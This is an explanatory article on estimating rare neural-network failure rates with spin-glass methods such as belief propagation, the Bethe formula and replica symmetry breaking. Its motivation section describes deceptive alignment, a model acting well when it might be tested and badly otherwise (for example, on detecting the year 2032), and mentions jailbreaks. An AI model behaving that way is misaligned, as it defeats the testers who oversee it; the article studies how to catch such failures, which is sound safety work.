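# Estimating rare neural network failures with spin-glass message passing

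## What does it mean to estimate a rare failure by counting?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which are set during training. It takes an input and returns an output, such as a label for a picture, a steering command, or the next word of a text. Training rewards good outputs on average, so a network can do very well overall and still produce something terrible on a few inputs. The obvious way to estimate how often that happens is to run the network on many inputs and count the failures. For a failure that occurs on one input in a billion, this usually takes too much computation.

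Statistical physicists have a similar problem. The atoms of a disordered magnet can be arranged in far more ways than anyone could list, and physicists want to know how many of those arrangements meet certain conditions. They have methods that estimate such numbers without checking each arrangement. Finding the share of inputs on which a network fails is also a counting problem of this kind, so the same methods might apply.

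Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task low probability estimation. It starts from a network M, a probability distribution D over inputs, and a test C that reads an output and returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

and the task is to estimate p at reasonable cost when it is too small for random sampling to pick up.

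Sampling means drawing N inputs from D, running the network on each, and reporting the fraction that fail. On average, this fraction equals the true failure probability p. Its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)/N), so for small p the relative error is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about a hundred failures, which means a hundred billion runs if p is 10⁻⁹. Even expecting one failure takes a billion runs, and there is a 37% chance that those runs produce none. When p is far below 1/N, the estimate is nearly always zero, and Wu and Hilton point out that one cannot tell from a zero whether p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Seeing no failures in N runs does rule out, with 95% confidence, any p above roughly 3/N, but making that bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many runs.

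### Why estimate a failure that nobody has seen

The simplest reason rare failures matter is the volume of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a failure probability of one in a million, at a million queries a day, gives one harmful output a day on average.

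A second reason is that inputs change. Users may send a system inputs that its testers did not, and some will deliberately try to make it fail. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safety training. A failure that is nearly impossible under D may then be common. When Jacob Hilton presented the work in *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), an audience member reasonably asked what use an estimate under D is in that case. A partial answer is that if real use makes no input more than k times as likely as D does, the failure probability in real use is at most kp. If k is one million, a p of 10⁻¹² gives a bound of 10⁻⁶, but a p of 10⁻⁶ gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative. The bound does not apply if real use includes inputs to which D gives zero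 probability.

The third reason drives most of the interest from AI safety researchers. A model might behave well whenever it could be under test and badly otherwise, which is known as deceptive alignment. Hilton's example is a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032 and changes its behaviour when it finds them. Testers could forge newspapers from 2032, but a capable model may detect details that do not fit. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the same concern that a system trying to subvert supervision may act only in the rare cases where supervision will predictably fail.

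A good estimator would spare the testers from having to produce a convincing forgery. They could randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that the distribution includes a convincing forgery, and then estimate how often the model misbehaves on that distribution. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a toy example of how to do this without finding the forgery. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if twenty features of the network are active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to estimate by sampling. But if all twenty always switched on together, it would be 1/100. Most of the difficulty is in accounting for this dependence correctly, which is what the physicists' methods are for.

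### What somebody has to specify first

D and C must be defined formally before any of this can start. An algorithm can't work with a description like "the requests people will send next year." Wu and Hilton used short strings of tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads), with each token drawn independently from a fixed list of probabilities. The tokens were hexadecimal characters in one case and common English words in another. Independence makes D easy to handle, but the resulting inputs look nothing like real text. They suggest that a separate generative model could supply D instead.

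The choice of input distribution also limits what we can learn from p. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, considers adding noise to the training inputs until the distribution is broad enough to contain catastrophic ones, but those inputs may be quite unrealistic. The center concedes that if a deceptive model misbehaves only on an input that the testers cannot construct or do not know about, an estimate under their distribution will miss the failure.

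The test C must also be a computation, but it can still cover properties that are usually described informally. Wu and Hilton's example is "the model writes buggy code", which can be made formal by giving the code to GPT-4 with a fixed question and checking whether the reply ends in yes. Angell and colleagues use a language model trained as a judge, and count a reply as harmful when its score is at least 0.75 out of 1. When C is itself a network, M followed by C is one larger network with a single yes/no output, and p is a property of that larger network.

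The probability p includes the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a million and the true failure rate is one in a billion. Then the judge raises about a thousand false alarms for every real failure, and even a perfect estimate of p mostly measures the judge's error rate. For this reason Wu and Hilton want a definition of catastrophe so demanding that a model could not meet it by accident. The judge can also miss real failures. The Alignment Research Center notes that a strong model might know of harmful actions that a weaker judge could not recognise. Hilton treats the choice of definition as a separate problem that would remain even if the estimation problem were solved.

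### Random inputs and random replies

So far M has been deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Wu and Hilton make their language model deterministic by setting its temperature to 0, so that it always picks its top-ranked token. Most chatbots instead draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, which adds a second source of chance. For a prompt x, we write r(x) for the probability that a randomly drawn reply fails the test. Angell and colleagues call this the query-risk, and Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability. The overall failure probability is the average of r(x) over prompts x drawn from D.

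Two models can share that average but fail in different ways. One might fail every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest, while another might fail one time in a million on every prompt. Repeating a single prompt will eventually reveal a failure in the second model, but in the first it will do so only if that prompt is one the model fails on.

The second kind of risk is easy to observe. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The model's top-ranked reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also holds the prompt fixed and estimates r(x), whereas Wu and Hilton average over prompts. Jones and colleagues combine the two kinds of risk into what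 they call aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when n queries get one reply each, which equals 1 − (1 − r(x₁))(1 − r(x₂))…(1 − r(xₙ)).

In principle, choosing replies at random doesn't change the problem much. Hilton observes that one can treat the random bits that select a reply as part of the input, which makes the model deterministic again. In practice, the sum becomes enormous. Yang and colleagues count about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. From here on, the counting concerns a deterministic network with random inputs unless stated otherwise.

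### From a probability to a count

For inputs that take separate values, the definition of p is a sum:

p = Σₓ D(x) · C(M(x)).

The failure probability p is a sum over all inputs, where each input contributes its probability if it makes the network fail and nothing if it does not. Physicists call a weighted sum over all configurations of a system a partition function, written Z. If every input is equally likely, p is the number of inputs that cause failure divided by the total number of inputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) counts these failures for a tiny network with two input values between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimals. Of the 10,201 possible inputs, 8,951 violate the safety condition, so the failure probability is 87.7%.

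In this form the network is still a sealed box inside each term. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, open it by turning each neuron into a constraint. They work with binarized networks, in which every neuron is either on or off. Their example has three inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, five hidden neurons v₁ to v₅ and one output y. The first hidden neuron adds up its inputs, shifts and rescales the total, and switches on if the result is not negative. With all the constants gathered on one side, this comes to a plain rule:

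v₁ = 1 exactly when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2.

Each of the other four hidden neurons is off for one input pattern (010, 100, 001 and 110 respectively) and on for the rest. The output is on when all five hidden neurons are on. Here, a failure means that the third input is on and the output is off.

The nine variables have 2⁹ = 512 configurations. Only eight satisfy the six neuron rules, one for each input, because the input determines the value of every hidden neuron and of the output. Of these eight, only the configuration with input 001 meets the failure condition, so p = 1/8 if the inputs are equally likely. Otherwise, p is the probability of input 001. For example, if each input bit is independently 1 with probability 0.1, then p = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Baluta and colleagues also consider an attacker who sets one weight of the first neuron to zero. Input 011 then fails too, and with equally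 likely inputs p doubles to 1/4.

The same recipe works for examples of any size. It multiplies together one factor for each neuron (1 if the neuron's output agrees with its inputs, 0 if not), one factor for the failure, and the weights D(x), then sums the product over every value of every variable. The result is p. In Parulekar and Liu's setting, the failure factor requires one chosen token to score higher than every other token. For networks with real-valued neurons, integrals replace some of the sums. Each input must determine all the hidden variables. If some hidden variable could take either value, the same bad input would be counted twice.

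The problem is still hard after this rewriting. Baluta and colleagues proved that exact counting for binarized networks is #P-hard, so a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any logical formula. Even a fast randomised method with a guaranteed relative error would disprove the standard conjecture in complexity theory that NP differs from RP. These results concern the worst case, so a fast method must fail on some networks but may still do well on many others.

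### Spin glasses, averages and typical cases

A spin glass is a magnetic material in which the interactions between atoms conflict. *Spin Glasses* (Tahriri, Mahdikhah and colleagues, 2025) describes the original examples, in which a few magnetic atoms sit at random places in a non-magnetic metal, such as manganese in copper. The distance between two atoms determines whether their energy is lower when they point the same way or opposite ways. In the simplest models, each atom is a spin s that equals +1 or −1, each interacting pair has a fixed random coupling J, and the energy is the sum of −J·s·s′ over the pairs. If the couplings among three spins favor alignment in two pairs and opposition in the third, no arrangement satisfies all three. Physicists call this frustration, and it is widespread in a large spin glass. The partition function Z adds up exp(−energy/temperature) over all arrangements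 of the spins. If the energy is the number of violated constraints, then as the temperature falls to zero, only arrangements with no violations still contribute, and Z becomes the number of solutions. In a neural network, the weights correspond to the fixed couplings, and the inputs and neurons correspond to the spins. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) notes that the methods work as well for bits or neurons as they do for atoms.

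Physicists mostly ask about a random family of systems rather than a single piece of metal, and a question about a family has two different answers. Suppose that among 1,000 random constraint problems, 999 have 10 solutions each and one has 10 million.

- The average value of Z is (999 × 10 + 10,000,000) / 1,000, or about 10,010.
- The typical value, from the mean of log₁₀ Z, is 10 to the power (999 × 1 + 7) / 1,000, or about 10.1.

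Only the second number describes any of the thousand problems, and it describes nearly all of them. Physicists call the average of Z annealed and the average of log Z quenched. Neri Merhav's lecture notes *Statistical Physics* (2013) explain that the annealed answer is never smaller than the quenched one. The annealed answer is also normally much easier to calculate.

In large systems, the gap between the average and the typical value can be huge. Castellani and Cavagna explain why in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*. If we divide a large system into many large blocks and neglect effects at the borders, the logarithms of the blocks' partition functions add. Their fluctuations largely cancel, so log Z per spin is nearly the same for every sample. But Z is the product of these partition functions, so a few samples with unusually large Z can dominate its average. An exact calculation of the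 average failure probability over random networks may therefore give a value far too high for almost every network in the family.

Someone about to deploy a network wants a single-instance estimate, meaning one for that particular network. Francesco Zamponi's lecture notes *Mean field theory of spin glasses* (2010) mention that computer scientists want this kind of estimate, whereas physicists usually average over instances. The Alignment Research Center shows the difference with a small logical formula. It has five true-or-false variables and three clauses, each of which rules out one setting of three of the variables. A random assignment satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8. The average number of solutions over all ways of negating the variables is exactly (7/8)³ × 32, or about 21.4, but this particular formula has 20.

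The replica method uses several copies of a random system to calculate the typical log Z for a family of systems. The typical value is close to the value for a particular random formula, because nobody chose the formula to be unusual. A trained network's weights, however, come from a long search for particular behaviour, so the center expects that treating the network as random would give a terrible estimate of how often it fails. Belief propagation passes messages between the variables and constraints of one given problem, so it can at least be applied to the network in question.

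## How does belief propagation count solutions?

Multiplying the probabilities of several conditions, as in the earlier twenty-feature example, is right only if the conditions are independent. For three independent conditions that each hold on one input in a million, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* estimates that this method needs about three million runs, while direct sampling needs around 10¹⁸.

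Multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer when the conditions share inputs. For example, a circuit has three inputs, each on or off with equal probability, and outputs (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃). Each inner gate is on with probability 1/4, so multiplying gives 1/16. But the output is on exactly when all three inputs are on, which has probability 1/8. The product is too low because both gates depend on x₂. If the first gate is on, then x₂ is on, so the second gate is on whenever x₃ is.

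Belief propagation (BP) multiplies probabilities in a way that takes such sharing into account. Researchers in several fields discovered it independently. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2024), in *Statistical Physics Methods in Optimization and Machine Learning*, trace it to work by Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls on magnets in 1935, Robert Gallager on error-correcting codes in 1962, and Judea Pearl on Bayesian inference in 1982.

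### The two message equations

BP runs on a factor graph, a diagram with one node for each variable, one node for each constraint, and a link between each constraint and every variable it involves. The circuit's factor graph is the chain x₁ – a – x₂ – b – x₃. Constraint a requires x₁ and x₂ to be on, and constraint b requires x₂ and x₃ to be on.

Let gᵢ(s) be the weight of value s for variable i, and let fₐ be 1 when constraint a holds and 0 when it doesn't. The partition function Z is the product of all the g's and f's, summed over every configuration. Z is the number of solutions if all the weights are 1, and a probability if each input value has weight 1/2, as in the circuit.

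Each link carries two messages, one in each direction. A message is a list of probabilities, one for each value the variable can take.

- χ(i→a, s) is the probability that variable i has value s when constraint a is absent from the problem.
- ψ(a→i, s) is the probability that variable i has value s judging from constraint a alone, without i's own weight or its other constraints.

The messages determine one another:

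χ(i→a, s) ∝ gᵢ(s) × ∏ ψ(b→i, s), with the product over all constraints b on variable i except a

ψ(a→i, s) ∝ Σ fₐ × ∏ χ(j→a, sⱼ), with the sum over all values of the other variables j in constraint a

The sign ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The first equation multiplies the variable's own weight by the messages from its other constraints. The second fixes variable i at s and adds up the probabilities of all settings of the constraint's other variables that satisfy the constraint. Both equations leave out the message travelling the opposite way along the same link, so that a variable's influence on a constraint doesn't come straight back to the variable as if it were new evidence.

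In the circuit, x₁ has no constraint besides a, so its message to a is (1/2, 1/2) for off and on. Constraint a cannot hold if x₂ is off, so a sends (0, 1) to x₂, and x₂ then sends (0, 1) to b. BP therefore evaluates b with x₂ certainly on, a fact that plain multiplication left out.

### From messages to an estimate of Z

The Bethe formula combines the final messages into an estimate of log Z:

log Z_Bethe = Σᵢ log Zᵢ + Σₐ log Zₐ − Σᵢₐ log Zᵢₐ

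It has one term for each variable, one for each constraint and one for each link:

- Zᵢ = Σₛ gᵢ(s) × ∏ₐ ψ(a→i, s)
- Zₐ = Σ fₐ × ∏ᵢ χ(i→a, sᵢ), summed over all settings of the constraint's variables
- Zᵢₐ = Σₛ χ(i→a, s) × ψ(a→i, s)

Krzakala and Zdeborová interpret Zᵢ as the factor by which Z changes when we add variable i, and Zₐ as the factor by which it changes when we add constraint a. Each factor includes the effect of the links attached to that variable or constraint, so the variable and constraint terms together count every link twice. Subtracting the link terms corrects for this.

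For the circuit, the three variable terms and two constraint terms each equal 1/2. The link terms are 1/2 for the two outer links and 1 for the two inner ones. The estimate is therefore (1/2)⁵ / (1/2)² = 1/8, which is correct.

BP is exact on any factor graph without loops (a tree), because fixing the value of one variable splits the rest of the problem into independent branches. Mori's *New Understanding of the Bethe Approximation and the Replica Method* (2013) gives an elimination procedure for trees whose running time grows in proportion to the number of links. Once loops are allowed, exact counting is as hard as the counting problems of the previous section, even if no variable appears in more than a fixed number of constraints. Krzakala and Zdeborová note that basically no problem of interest is a tree.

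### The cavity argument

Physicists use the cavity argument to justify applying the same equations to other graphs. If we remove constraint a and count the solutions of the remaining problem, the number of solutions with a put back is exactly that count times the fraction of those solutions that satisfy a. To find this fraction, we need the joint distribution of the variables in a when a is absent. The cavity argument treats these variables as independent, so their joint distribution is the product of the messages χ, and the fraction is the term Zₐ.

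Removing b from the circuit leaves a problem with Z = 1/4. In its solutions, x₂ is always on and x₃ is on half the time, so b holds in half of them, and restoring it gives Z = 1/8. With b removed, x₂ and x₃ are independent because only b connected them. In a graph with loops, other paths still connect the neighbours of a removed constraint. According to *The cavity method* (Braunstein and Semerijan, 2022), these neighbours are still nearly independent if the remaining paths between them are long and correlations die out fast enough along those paths.

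*Cavity Method* (Del Ferraro, Wang and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the original version of the argument, which adds a spin to a magnet instead of removing a constraint. Each of the magnet's N spins interacts weakly with every other. The calculation assumes that the correlation between any two spins is only about 1/√N, so the total influence on the added spin is a sum of many nearly independent contributions and follows a bell curve. The calculation works at high temperature, but at low temperature it gives a negative entropy, which would mean fewer than one available configuration, so the assumption must be false there.

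### What a loop does to the count

The simplest problem with a loop has three variables in a ring and an OR on each pair, so that at least one of any two neighbours must be on. It has four solutions, since at most one variable can be off. To see what BP makes of it, write the OR as a 2-by-2 matrix with a 1 for each allowed pair of values and a 0 for the forbidden one:

T = (0 1 / 1 1), where the slash separates the rows.

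The entries of T × T count the ways to get from one value to another across two constraints, and those of T³ across three. A ring has to finish at the value where it started, so its number of solutions is the sum of the diagonal entries of T³, known as the trace. Mori proves this rule for rings of any length. The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues, and those of T solve λ² = λ + 1. They are λ₁ = 1.618 (the golden ratio) and λ₂ = −0.618, so the count is

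λ₁³ + λ₂³ = 4.236 − 0.236 = 4.

BP computes only the first term. Each time a message crosses a constraint, BP multiplies it by T and rescales it. If all messages start at (1/2, 1/2), the probability of "on" becomes 2/3, then 3/5, 5/8 and 8/13. These ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers converge to about 0.618. The final message is an eigenvector of T, so multiplying it by T scales it by λ₁. The other factors in the Bethe formula cancel, leaving one factor of λ₁ for each of the three constraints, so the estimate is λ₁³ ≈ 4.236.

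Vontobel (2025), in *Understanding the Ratio of the Partition Sum to its Bethe Approximation*, proves the general result that the Bethe estimate for a single loop is the larger eigenvalue of the whole loop's matrix, while the true Z is the sum of both eigenvalues. The proof assumes that all four entries of the matrix are positive, which holds here because T³ = (1 2 / 2 3).

On longer rings the missing term shrinks quickly. With ten variables, the true count is 123 and the Bethe estimate is λ₁¹⁰ = 122.99. BP's probabilities for single variables are also inexact. In the ring of three, it gives each variable a 0.724 probability of being on, while the true value is 0.75. Weiss's *Correctness of Local Probability Propagation in Graphical Models with Loops* shows that on a single loop the messages contain enough information to correct such errors.

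If we replace each OR with the condition that its two variables must differ, there are no solutions, because three variables with only two possible values cannot all differ from one another. The matrix is (0 1 / 1 0), with eigenvalues 1 and −1, and the trace rule correctly gives 1³ + (−1)³ = 0. Messages of (1/2, 1/2) satisfy the BP equations, but the Bethe formula then gives 1. If solutions represented failures and all inputs were equally likely, BP would put the probability of an impossible failure at 1/8. The estimate is 1 for rings of every length, although every odd ring of this kind has no solutions and every even ring has two.

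A result that Vontobel uses explains where the 1 comes from. It considers M copies of the factor graph, with the links cut and reconnected at random between the copies so that every node still has the same kinds of neighbours. As M grows, the M-th root of the average number of solutions over all such rewirings approaches the Bethe estimate. Two copies of a triangle are equally likely to form two separate triangles or one ring of six. Under the must-differ rule, the two triangles have no solutions and the ring has two, so the average is 1 and its square root is 1. Under the OR rule, the two triangles have 4 × 4 = 16 solutions and the ring has 18. The square root of their average is 4.12, about halfway from the true 4 to BP's 4.236. BP's equations do not distinguish the triangle from the larger rings because they use only each node's immediate surroundings, which are the same in all of them.

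### Why large random problems look like trees

In a large random problem with few constraints per variable, short loops are rare. If each variable has c neighbours on average, roughly c^d others lie within d steps of it, and a path is unlikely to return to its start until c^d is comparable with the total number of variables, N. The shortest loop through a typical variable is therefore about log N / log c steps long, or around 13 steps for a million variables with three neighbours each. Within a shorter distance, the neighbourhood of most variables is a tree, so the cavity argument may be right.

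BP can fail even on long loops if correlations do not decay along them, as the rings show. In the OR ring, the influence of one variable on another is multiplied by |λ₂/λ₁| = 0.38 for each constraint between them, and BP's relative error falls from 5.9% with three variables to less than 0.01% with ten. In the must-differ ring the factor is 1, so knowing one variable fixes all the others, however far away, and BP is wrong at every length. Krzakala and Zdeborová expect BP to give log Z correctly to leading order in N when the graph is locally a tree and correlations decay fast enough.

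An ordinary neural network layer does not satisfy the first condition. In the small binarized network of the previous section, every hidden neuron reads all three inputs. The path from x₁ through the first neuron's constraint to x₂, then back to x₁ through the second neuron's constraint, is a loop of four links. Any layer in which neurons share two or more inputs has such loops. Approximate message passing, a relative of BP for dense problems, relies on weak individual influences rather than long loops.

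### From one problem to a random family

BP, as described so far, estimates the number of solutions to one particular problem. The same equations can also predict the typical number for a family of random problems, without generating any of them.

The calculation is easy when every variable has the same number of neighbours. Zdeborová and Mézard (2008), in *Constraint satisfaction problems with isolated solutions are hard*, point out that all the messages can then be equal, which leaves only a couple of equations to solve. For example, suppose each variable has three neighbours and there is an OR on every linked pair. Let x be the probability that a variable is on when we ignore one neighbour. If the variable is off, the other two neighbours must both be on, which has weight x². If it is on, they are unrestricted, so the weight is 1. Therefore x = 1/(1 + x²), which gives x = 0.682.

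For constraints on pairs, the Bethe formula multiplies together one factor for each variable and divides by one factor for each pair. The variable factor is 1 + x³ = 1.318 and the pair factor is 1 − (1 − x)² = 0.899. There are 1.5 pairs per variable, so the predicted number of solutions is about 1.546^N. The same numbers apply to any single graph of this kind. For example, the Petersen graph has ten variables with three neighbours each and no loop shorter than five. BP estimates that it has 77.8 solutions, and the exact count is 76.

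When the number of neighbours varies, or the constraints themselves are random, the messages differ from link to link. What we need then is the distribution of messages across a large random problem. Population dynamics finds it numerically. In the version that Krzakala and Zdeborová give as an exercise, the computer keeps a pool of perhaps 100,000 messages and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random number of neighbours, and any random constants, from the distributions that define the family.
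2. Pick that many messages at random from the pool.
3. Put them through the BP equations to get a new message.
4. Write the new message into the pool in place of an old one.

After enough rounds, the distribution of messages in the pool stops changing, although individual messages still change. The pool then represents the messages one would find by generating a huge random problem, running BP on it and picking links at random. Drawing messages independently in step 2 uses the cavity assumption again.

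The pool also gives the typical log Z, which is calculated from how log Z changes when the problem grows by one variable. For constraints on pairs, a new variable brings c links on average, but a problem with N + 1 variables should have only c/2 more links than one with N. So the calculation averages the log of the variable factor over random draws from the pool and subtracts c/2 times the average log of the pair factor. The result is log Z per variable in the limit of large N. It predicts the typical value because the calculation averages log Z rather than Z.

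For some families of problems, the prediction is a simple formula. Krząkała and Zdeborová (2007), in *Phase Transitions and Computational Difficulty in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, consider colouring a random graph with q colours so that no two linked points share a colour. The graph has N points, with c neighbours each on average. When links are few, the only solution of the BP equations gives every colour probability 1/q, and the predicted number of colourings is q^N × (1 − 1/q)^(cN/2). For 100 points, four colours and an average of four neighbours, that is about 10³⁵. Multiplying the constraints' separate probabilities gives the same result, so BP adds nothing to the simple method here.

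### Correcting for short loops

Several methods can correct the estimate when loops are short. Michael Chertkov and Vladimir Chernyak showed in 2006 that Z is exactly the Bethe estimate times a sum over parts of the graph that have no dead ends, known as generalised loops. *Graph polynomials and approximation of partition functions with Loopy Belief Propagation* (2009) derives this loop series for two-valued variables linked in pairs. On a ring of n variables the sum has just two terms, 1 + (λ₂/λ₁)ⁿ, which corrects the estimate from 4.236 to 4 for the OR triangle and from 1 to 0 for the must-differ triangle. The number of generalised loops grows very quickly in larger graphs, so *Truncating the loop series expansion for Belief Propagation* keeps only some of the terms, and *MCMC assisted by Belief Propagation* (2016) uses random sampling. Another approach, which Mori reviews, passes messages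 between clusters of variables, so that the short loops lie inside a cluster. Coolen (2016) observed that the loop-corrected methods of the time all tended to fail on graphs with many short loops. Kirkley, Cantwell and Newman (2020) have since derived a form of BP for such graphs, along with an expression for the partition function.

### Messages that never settle, and messages that settle in several ways

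On a tree, one sweep in from the ends and one back out gives every message its final value. With loops, BP starts from a guess and applies the equations repeatedly, and the messages aren't guaranteed to stop changing. In the must-differ triangle, for example, if every message starts at (0.9, 0.1), each constraint swaps the two numbers. Three swaps around the ring reverse the message, so the messages alternate forever. Averaging each new message with the old one, a common remedy, stops the oscillation here, and the messages settle at (1/2, 1/2). But the estimate is still 1 for a problem with no solutions, so convergence is not evidence that the count is right.

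There is also no general rule for whether the Bethe estimate is too high or too low. It was too high for the OR triangle and is too low for must-differ rings of even length, where it gives 1 instead of 2. But Krzakala and Zdeborová note that the estimate is never above the true Z if all the interactions are attractive, meaning that they favour equal values.

The equations may also have several solutions, or fixed points. Vontobel analyses a family of graphs in which each constraint joins three variables and has weight 1 if they are all equal and θ if they are not. Among messages that are the same on every link, there is one fixed point when θ is at least 1/5 and three when it is smaller. The single fixed point is (1/2, 1/2), which gives the two values equal probability. At θ = 0.1 it is still a fixed point but is unstable, so a tiny disturbance moves the messages away from it. The other two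 are stable, and each puts about 87% of the probability on a different value. The starting messages determine which of these two BP reaches.

One way to choose between fixed points is to take the largest estimate, as Vontobel's definition of the Bethe estimate does. Every fixed point is a stationary point of the Bethe formula, where small changes to the messages have no first-order effect on the estimate. In the example, the two stable fixed points are mirror images, so they give the same estimate, one for configurations that lean towards 0 and one for those that lean towards 1. But in random constraint problems, the solutions may break up into an enormous number of separate groups as constraints are added, and Krząkała and Zdeborová argue that each group has its own BP fixed point.

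## What is replica symmetry breaking, and what does it do to the count?

When the solutions split into separate clusters like this, physicists call it replica symmetry breaking (RSB). Within a cluster, one can get from any solution to any other by changing a few variables at a time, but no such path leads to another cluster.

The plain BP estimate of log Z per variable stays correct as long as the solutions are spread over a huge number of clusters, each holding a tiny share. Once a few clusters hold most of the solutions, the estimate is too high.

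### The replica method

The name comes from the replica method, which finds the typical value of Z from averages of its powers. The method uses the fact that (Zʳ − 1)/r approaches log Z as r shrinks to zero. In the earlier example, 999 of the 1,000 problems have 10 solutions and one has 10 million. Averaging Zʳ over the problems and taking the r-th root gives about 316,000 for r = 2, 10,010 for r = 1, 40 for r = 1/2 and 10.3 for r = 0.1. Smaller powers give the exceptional problem less weight, so the result approaches the typical value, 10.1, as r shrinks to zero.

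The averages are easiest to calculate when r is a whole number, since Z² is the number of pairs of solutions, Z³ the number of triples, and so on. The solutions in each pair or triple are called replicas. In random 3-SAT, for example, each constraint, called a clause, rules out one of the eight settings of three random true-or-false variables, so an assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) gives the probability that two assignments both satisfy a clause as 3/4 + z³/8, where z is the fraction of variables on which they agree. At z = 1/2 this is 49/64, or (7/8)², as if the two assignments were independent. It rises to 7/8 at z = 1, so averaging over random clauses favours pairs of similar assignments.

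With r replicas, the average depends on an r × r table of how closely each pair agrees. To continue the formula from whole numbers down to r = 0, physicists have to guess the form of this table. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, is that all pairs agree equally. For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, a magnet in which every spin interacts weakly with every other, this guess gives the impossible negative entropy of the previous section. Giorgio Parisi instead arranged the replicas in groups within groups, with closer agreement inside each group. Braunstein and Semerjian call a table whose size shrinks to zero "to say the least, a questionable mathematical construction", but mathematicians have proved that Parisi's predictions for this magnet are correct.

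### The overlap between two solutions

One can also define symmetry breaking without shrinking r to zero, using the overlap between two randomly drawn solutions of the same problem. The overlap is the fraction of variables on which they agree minus the fraction on which they differ, so it is 1 for identical solutions and 0 for solutions that agree on half the variables.

Ding and colleagues call a large problem replica symmetric if the overlap is nearly the same for almost every pair of solutions. In one-step RSB, the overlap has two possible values, a higher one for solutions in the same cluster and a lower one for solutions in different clusters. *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems* gives an early estimate for 3-SAT that solutions in different clusters differ on about 30% of the variables, an overlap of 0.4. Two-step RSB has clusters inside larger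 clusters and three possible overlaps. In full RSB, the nesting never ends and the overlap can take a continuous range of values. Parisi's solution of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model has full RSB.

The overlap matters for BP because its spread measures the average correlation between pairs of variables. In a sparse random problem, most pairs of variables are far apart. If the overlap varies between pairs of solutions, distant variables must therefore be correlated, which violates the assumption behind the cavity argument that they are uncorrelated.

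### What happens as constraints are added

Random k-SAT is the same problem with k variables in each clause. Physicists follow its solutions as the number of clauses per variable grows. *Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability* (2008) describes this sequence for large problems:

1. With few clauses, nearly all solutions belong to one connected mass.
2. At the clustering threshold, the mass breaks up into exponentially many clusters, each with a negligible share of the solutions.
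3. At the condensation threshold, most of the solutions come to lie in a small number of clusters, which stays bounded as the problem grows.
4. At the satisfiability threshold, the last clusters disappear. Just before that, each still contains a very large number of solutions.

Cavity calculations give the thresholds below, measured in clauses per variable for k-SAT and in average neighbours per point for graph colouring. Krząkała and Zdeborová tabulated the colouring thresholds.

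| Problem | Clustering | Condensation | No solutions beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.267 |
| 4-SAT | 9.38 | 9.55 | 9.93 |
| 3 colours | 4 | 4 | 4.687 |
| 4 colours | 8.353 | 8.46 | 8.901 |

In 4-SAT, plain BP still gives the right exponent from 9.38 to 9.55, even though the solutions are clustered. 3-SAT has no such interval, so the plain estimate goes wrong as soon as the clusters form. The satisfiability threshold varies slightly between sources, and *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (Schwardt and Budich, 2026) uses 4.262 for 3-SAT.

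Physicists do not all use the term "replica symmetry breaking" for the same stage, but the threshold that matters for the count is condensation. Ding and colleagues apply the term from condensation onwards. Between clustering and condensation, two random solutions almost never share a cluster, so their overlap still has only one value. *Interacting Copies of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Angelini, Budzynski and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2025) applies the term from clustering onwards, because two solutions drawn from the same cluster are by then more alike than two drawn from the whole set.

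### Counting clusters by size

The one-step theory sorts the clusters by size. In a problem with N variables, suppose that a cluster of size s contains exp(Ns) solutions, and that there are exp(N·C(s)) clusters of that size. The function C(s) is called the complexity. Clusters of size s then contribute exp(N[C(s) + s]) solutions in total. When N is large, the size with the largest exponent outweighs all the others, so

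log Z / N = the maximum of C(s) + s, over all s with C(s) ≥ 0.

The condition is needed because when C(s) is negative, the average number of such clusters is far below one, so a typical problem has none.

A made-up complexity curve shows what happens without the condition. Let

C(s) = 0.02 − (s − 0.10)²/0.18.

Without the condition, C(s) + s is largest at s = 0.19, where it equals 0.165. But C(0.19) is −0.025, so with 1,000 variables the average number of clusters of this size is e⁻²⁵, and only about one problem in 72 billion has such a cluster. Those rare problems have so many solutions that they dominate the average, just as the one exceptional problem did among the thousand.

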